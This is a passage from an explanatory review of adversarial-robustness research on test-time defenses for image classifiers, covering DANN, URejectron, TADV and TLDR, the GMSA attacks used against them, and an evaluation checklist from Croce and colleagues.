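For every new test set, Chen and colleagues trained a DANN from scratch, with the labeled training images as one source and the unlabeled attacked images as the second. It did well under the simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under FPA was 54.0% without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained static model of the same design scored 39.5% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who had used only FPA would have concluded that DANN was the better defense.

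GMSA-AVG reduced DANN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.5%, and GMSA-MIN reduced it to 8.6%. On MNIST, DANN's accuracy was 96.8% under FPA, 79.4% under GMSA-AVG and 6.2% under GMSA-MIN. Each time DANN was retrained, it learned to handle the images that FPA had found.

The forerunner offers an explanation for the 79.4%. When the attacker ran GMSA-AVG against simulated copies of DANN, the copy trained on the best attack set had a robust accuracy of only 11.0%. The real defender then trained on the same images with different random numbers and scored 79.4%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the attacker's earlier copies had also resisted this attack set, with robust accuracy as high as 71.3%. Averaging the loss over the copies obscured this, whereas GMSA-MIN would have given the attack set a low score.

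They also trained DANN five times on the same attack sets with different random seeds, and the scores varied little. This suggests that the defender's 79.4% was typical and the attacker's 11.0% was unusual. GMSA returns the round that does the most damage in the attacker's simulation, so it can pick a round that did well by chance.

FPA's failure on CIFAR-10 also depended on how the team trained DANN. In the earlier paper, FPA alone cut DANN's robust accuracy to 8.6%, and GMSA-MIN cut it to 0.1%. According to the two papers, the weight on confusing the discriminator rose during training to 0.1 in the earlier paper and to 1 in the ICLR version. The heavier weight may have made DANN adapt more strongly to each attack set, which would make FPA less effective.

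### URejectron

The team tested URejectron on photographs of ten types of German traffic sign. The classifier was a standard deep network that labeled 99.6% of its validation images correctly. Like Goldwasser and colleagues in their experiments, the team used the simplified version of URejectron, with a single discriminator. Half of the images in each test set were normal and half were attacked. All the attacks were transfer attacks on the fixed classifier, with no repeated rounds of attack and defense.

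Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the classifier alone got only 3.7% of the attacked images right, but URejectron worked as intended and refused the attacked images. The team then switched to the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Instead of working within a fixed budget, CW looks for a small change that is just enough to alter the label. For a perturbation δ, it minimizes

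‖δ‖² + c · max( Z(y) − max over k ≠ y of Z(k), 0 ).

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second measures how far the true class leads the best wrong class, and it drops to zero once the classifier makes a mistake. After that, only the size of the perturbation is left to minimize. The constant c, which the team set to 1, controls the balance between the two terms.

The classifier got none of the CW images right, and the discriminator failed to detect many of them because they looked so much like clean images. URejectron therefore accepted those images, and its error rate was high.

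The opposite problem appeared when the team made the normal images slightly brighter. The classifier still labeled 98.9% of them correctly, but Chen and colleagues report that URejectron rejected them all. Its discriminator had learned to recognize test images that differed from the training images, and it detected the added brightness even though the change was harmless. This would be a serious weakness in a system that reads road signs in changing light.

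Neither result contradicts the theorem in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper. The theorem covers the full algorithm, not the single discriminator that the team trained, and it gives no useful guarantee for deep networks. If the theorem's conditions had held, the CW result would be a counterexample. Goldwasser and colleagues had written that a simple discriminator might be enough for some applications but that guarantees would need a more sophisticated algorithm. The CW result shows that the simple version can fail against small perturbations, which Goldwasser and colleagues had barely tested.

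The brightness result is even less relevant to the theorem, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier paper. The limit on refusals covers only the unaltered test images, so URejectron could refuse every brightened sign and still meet its guarantee.

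## Retraining with secret randomness, and what later studies found

In the ICLR paper, Chen and colleagues found that one defense, which they call transductive adversarial training (TADV), was clearly more robust than its static model under every attack they tried. When a batch of test images arrives, the defender adversarially trains a new model from scratch, using fresh random numbers that the attacker never sees, and then uses it to label the batch.

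To attack TADV, the team trained ten models with its own random numbers and used GMSA to look for perturbations that would fool all ten. Acting as the defender, the team then trained one more model and tested it on the same images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Data | Static model, AutoAttack | TADV, AutoAttack transferred | TADV, PGD transferred | TADV, FPA | TADV, GMSA-AVG | TADV, GMSA-MIN |
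|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.6 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 57.8 |

Against the best attack, TADV gained 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on MNIST, and it lost no accuracy on clean images. As with DENT, part of the gain may come from the choice of attacks, because the team tested the static models with AutoAttack and the defense with PGD-based attacks. In the team's RMC experiments, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.5% accuracy under PGD and 87.7% under AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% and 44.3%. Differences of that size would explain most of TADV's gain on MNIST but less than a third of it on CIFAR-10.

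### Does TADV learn from the test images?

TADV's name suggests that it learns from the test images, and the paper's introduction describes retraining "on a new batch of test-time data". But the training details include only clean and attacked training images, in equal parts. As described, the defender draws new random numbers when the test images arrive but doesn't use those images for retraining. TADV still fits the rules of the game, but it would not be transductive in the sense of learning from its inputs.

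This changes the attacker's problem. If r stands for the defender's random numbers and F(r) for the model they produce, the attacker wants

max over V′ in N(V) of the average over r of L( F(r), V′ ).

The images no longer affect the model, so the attacker doesn't have to solve one optimization problem inside another. The attacker only has to find perturbations that work on a typical model from this recipe, and can estimate the average over such models by training several. FPA has no purpose here because the defense doesn't respond to the images, and FPA did about as well as plain transferred PGD.

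It also shows that the extra robustness comes from the attacker not having the right model. Each model that TADV trains is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack cuts such a network's accuracy to about 45% when the attacker has a copy. Harmful perturbations therefore exist for more than half of the images, but the attacker fails to find some of them.

It is unclear how long that protection would last against more effort. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 59% when models were attacked one at a time and 54.1% when ten were attacked together. Chen and colleagues don't report results for more than ten models, and they claim robustness only against the attacks they considered. For comparison, Croce and colleagues averaged gradients over 200 random runs to attack a defense that adds noise to its inputs, and they measured its robust accuracy at 33.7% instead of the reported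 69.7%. Rerunning that defense takes little compute, while each new run of TADV on CIFAR-10 takes 110 passes through 50,000 training images, with ten PGD steps to make each attacked image.

The defender also has to do a full training run for each batch. If the test images really play no part, the defender could at least train the models in advance, but could use each one only once, since an attacker who can query a model repeatedly can learn about it.

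### An earlier defense and a theorem

The team's June 2021 draft had a different positive result. Adversarial training via representation matching, or ATRM, combines adversarial training with the idea behind DANN. It minimizes

average loss on D′ + α · d( φ(D′), φ(U′) ),

where D′ is the set of attacked training images, U′ the set of test images and φ the network's internal representation. The distance d reflects how well a discriminator can tell the two sets apart. ATRM therefore does learn from the test images.

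In the draft, Chen and colleagues report that GMSA-AVG, again the strongest attack, left ATRM at 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on MNIST, compared with 41.1% and 91.6% for the static models under PGD. TADV did about as well as ATRM, at 54.1% and 94.3%. The CIFAR-10 networks differed somewhat, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the matching added little and that most of the benefit came from retraining that the attacker couldn't see. The ICLR paper reports TADV and leaves ATRM out.

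The draft also contains a proof that test inputs can help in principle. For any ν between 0 and 1/3, there are two-class problems on which every static learner has an expected error of at least (1 − ν)/2, while some transductive learner has an error of at most ν. With ν = 0.1, these bounds are 45% and 10%.

The constructed problem has one class of points scattered around a center μ and the other around −μ, in a space with very many dimensions. The noise is too strong to estimate μ from the training set accurately enough for a robust classifier. The transductive learner fits a rough linear classifier to part of the training data and holds back the rest. When the attacked point x′ arrives, the learner tilts the classifier in two ways, once so that x′ falls well inside the first class and once so that it falls well inside the second. It then tests both versions on the held-back data and keeps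 the one with fewer errors. Because x′ still carries some information about μ, the version tilted toward its true class makes fewer errors. That version may do badly on other points, but the learner only has to classify x′.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give a more general result in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, for classes of models with a bounded VC dimension d. The best known upper bound on a static learner's robust error grows with 2 to the power d, which is about a million when d is 20, while the bound for their transductive learner grows only in proportion to d. These are both upper bounds, and someone may yet find a better one for static learners. The transductive bound also needs a stronger assumption about the data. In its simplest form, it requires that some model in the class make no errors even when the attacker has twice the actual budget.

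### Adding the option to refuse

Jha and several of the same co-authors then tried to weaken that requirement by letting the classifier refuse inputs, as URejectron does. The final version of this work, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), presents a defense called TLDR, which refuses an image if a small further change would alter its label.

To see why, let ε be the attacker's budget, x a clean image and z the attacked version, and let w be the point a third of the way from x to z. Suppose the model labels w correctly and gives the same label to everything within ε/3 of w. The distance from w to z is at most 2ε/3, so the regions within ε/3 of w and z touch. If the model also gives one label to everything within ε/3 of z, that label must be the correct one. If it doesn't, the defense refuses z, which counts as a success because the attacker changed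 the image. If the attacker left the image alone, x, w and z are the same point, and the defense accepts it with the right label.

With this step, the guarantee requires a model without errors at only two thirds of the attacker's budget instead of twice the budget. But the defender sees z without knowing w, so the learner in the proof looks for a model that works for every possible w, and it may find none. Palumbo and colleagues can rule that out in general only under the old condition, at twice the budget.

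The practical version uses TADV's hidden randomness and, halfway through training, adds a loss term for the test images. For each test image, the defender takes the model's current label, searches for a perturbation that changes it, and trains the model to keep that label despite the perturbation. After training, the defender runs PGD around each test image and rejects the image if PGD finds a different label within a quarter of the attacker's budget.

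Attacking TLDR took more than running GMSA on it. With the usual loss, GMSA left 85.3% on CIFAR-10, which made it weaker than transferred AutoAttack at 75.6%. The usual loss rewards errors but ignores refusals, and a misclassified image near a class boundary does the attacker no good if TLDR refuses it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore used

cross-entropy(z, y) + λ · ‖z − p(z)‖,

where p(z) is the point within the refusal radius at which the model is most torn between its top two classes. The second term is large when the nearest doubtful point is far away, so the attack looks for wrong answers that the defense will accept. While the model still gives the right label, the attack switches this term off, because otherwise it would hold the image back from crossing the boundary. The attack also leaves an image untouched if the defense seems likely to refuse or mislabel the original. With this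 loss, GMSA brought TLDR down to 73.9%.

URejectron did much worse when the team attacked it with GMSA and a loss designed for its discriminator. It scored 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10, and with its best setting on CIFAR-10 it rejected nothing. With other settings it rejected nearly everything and scored close to zero, because rejecting an untouched image counts as an error.

### How much the test images contribute

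Palumbo and colleagues also tested TLDR with and without each of its two additions. All four versions retrain with hidden randomness. The table shows their robust accuracy, in percent, under the stronger version of GMSA.

| May refuse | Learns from test images | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.6 | 93.5 |
| No | Yes | 51.6 | 90.0 |
| Yes | No | 72.5 | 97.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 73.9 | 96.7 |

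The version in the first row is essentially TADV with a different training schedule. Without refusals, learning from the test images made no difference on CIFAR-10 and worsened results on MNIST. With refusals, it raised the result by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.8 on MNIST. These are single figures with no spread between runs, so the 1.4-point gain could be chance. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that robust prediction on MNIST is easy enough that learning from the test images helps little.

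On CIFAR-10, a static adversarially trained network scored 44.8%. The option to refuse inputs raised the score to 63.4%, retraining with secret randomness raised it to 72.5%, and learning from the test images raised it to 73.9%. The gains are only roughly comparable because the attacks differed from step to step, but this last step, the idea that started this line of defenses, contributed least.

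Another of their experiments shows how much hidden randomness can inflate a defense's measured robustness. The attacks were limited in the overall size of the change, not the change to each pixel. On MNIST, AutoAttack reduced the static model's accuracy to 0%, while GMSA left TADV's at 91.3%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 44.5% and 81.3%. TADV's models come from the same kind of training as the static one and should be about as easy to fool once the attacker has a copy. Gaps this wide probably mean that the perturbations transferred badly, or that the PGD search inside GMSA was much weaker than AutoAttack.

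The main results come from a larger network, where TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Palumbo and colleagues compare these with 71.1% and 42.7%, the best static results they knew of in 2024. But the static models had to label every image correctly, while TLDR also got credit for refusing to label attacked images. In the small network, refusal alone added 18.6 points, more than the larger network's 10.5-point lead over the best static model on CIFAR-10.

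Florian Tramèr's 2022 proof gives a way to check claims of this kind. He showed that a robust classifier that may refuse can be turned, with an impractical amount of computing, into one that never refuses and is equally robust at half the budget. A very high score with refusals therefore implies that a very high score without them is possible at half the budget. If nobody has come near that second score, the first probably comes from a weak attack. In the 2023 preprint, Palumbo and colleagues put the ceiling at 79% and noted that their 73.9% stayed below it. The later 81.6% is above that ceiling, so the 2023 check can't be used to support it. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the ceiling presumably rises as static models improve, and Tramèr's proof is about static models anyway.

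The 2024 paper uses a different check, which plants adversarial examples in modified models and counts how often the attack finds one. To pass, the attack must find one 95% of the time. It did so about 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and, depending on the setting, between 93.5% and 95.3% of the time on MNIST. Palumbo and colleagues concede that some of these results technically fail and that a slightly stronger attack may exist. They could run this check only on the static form of the attack, not on GMSA.

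TLDR takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and the defender must retrain for every batch. Palumbo and colleagues recommend it only where users can wait, with batches about as large as the training set to spread the computation over more inputs.

### Nine other defenses and a checklist

Croce and colleagues, who had no part in GMSA, tested nine defenses that optimize something at test time and found every one less robust than its designers had reported. One of the researchers, Evan Shelhamer, had co-written DENT. Most of the nine defenses adjust the image before passing it to a fixed classifier, so they are not closely related to TADV, but they raise the same problem for an evaluator.

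Four of them made an already robust model worse. For example, a defense called AID-purifier, which adjusts each image until a discriminator no longer flags it as suspicious, lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 43.8%. Four others made very weak models more robust, but still far less robust than adversarial training does. One of these had a reported robust accuracy of 51.0%, which Croce and colleagues cut to 3.7% by averaging the gradients from each stage of the clean-up instead of using only the final image. That defense also made each prediction 518 times slower, the largest slowdown among the nine. The smallest was a factor of 2.

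The ninth defense made no difference. It changes each image slightly to make the classifier more confident in its first answer, an idea close to DENT's. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it hinders attacks that rely on the classifier's confidence. The designers had reported 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defense.

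No single attack was best against all nine. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend a series of tests for anyone who evaluates a defense of this kind:

- Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, and include the perturbations that failed to fool the first model.
- Use attacks that need no gradients to check that the defense really is more robust than the static model.
- Attack the complete defense with strong gradient methods wherever possible.
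- Where gradients fail, try several differentiable stand-ins for the test-time step.
- If the defense uses random numbers, average over many runs or fix them.
- Always design an attack for the particular defense, and expect it to beat the general ones.

Following the last point would have revealed the problem with GMSA's usual loss on TLDR, because GMSA did worse there than AutoAttack despite being designed for such defenses. The advice on random numbers applies most directly to TADV. Croce and colleagues fixed the random numbers for one of their nine defenses to see how much of its robustness was due to chance, and its score fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. If the evaluator fixed them for TADV, and the retraining does ignore the test images, the attacker could train an exact copy of the defender's model. TADV would then be a static model, with a robust accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10. For TLDR,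 the same test would show how much protection remains when the defender's only advantage is having seen the images.
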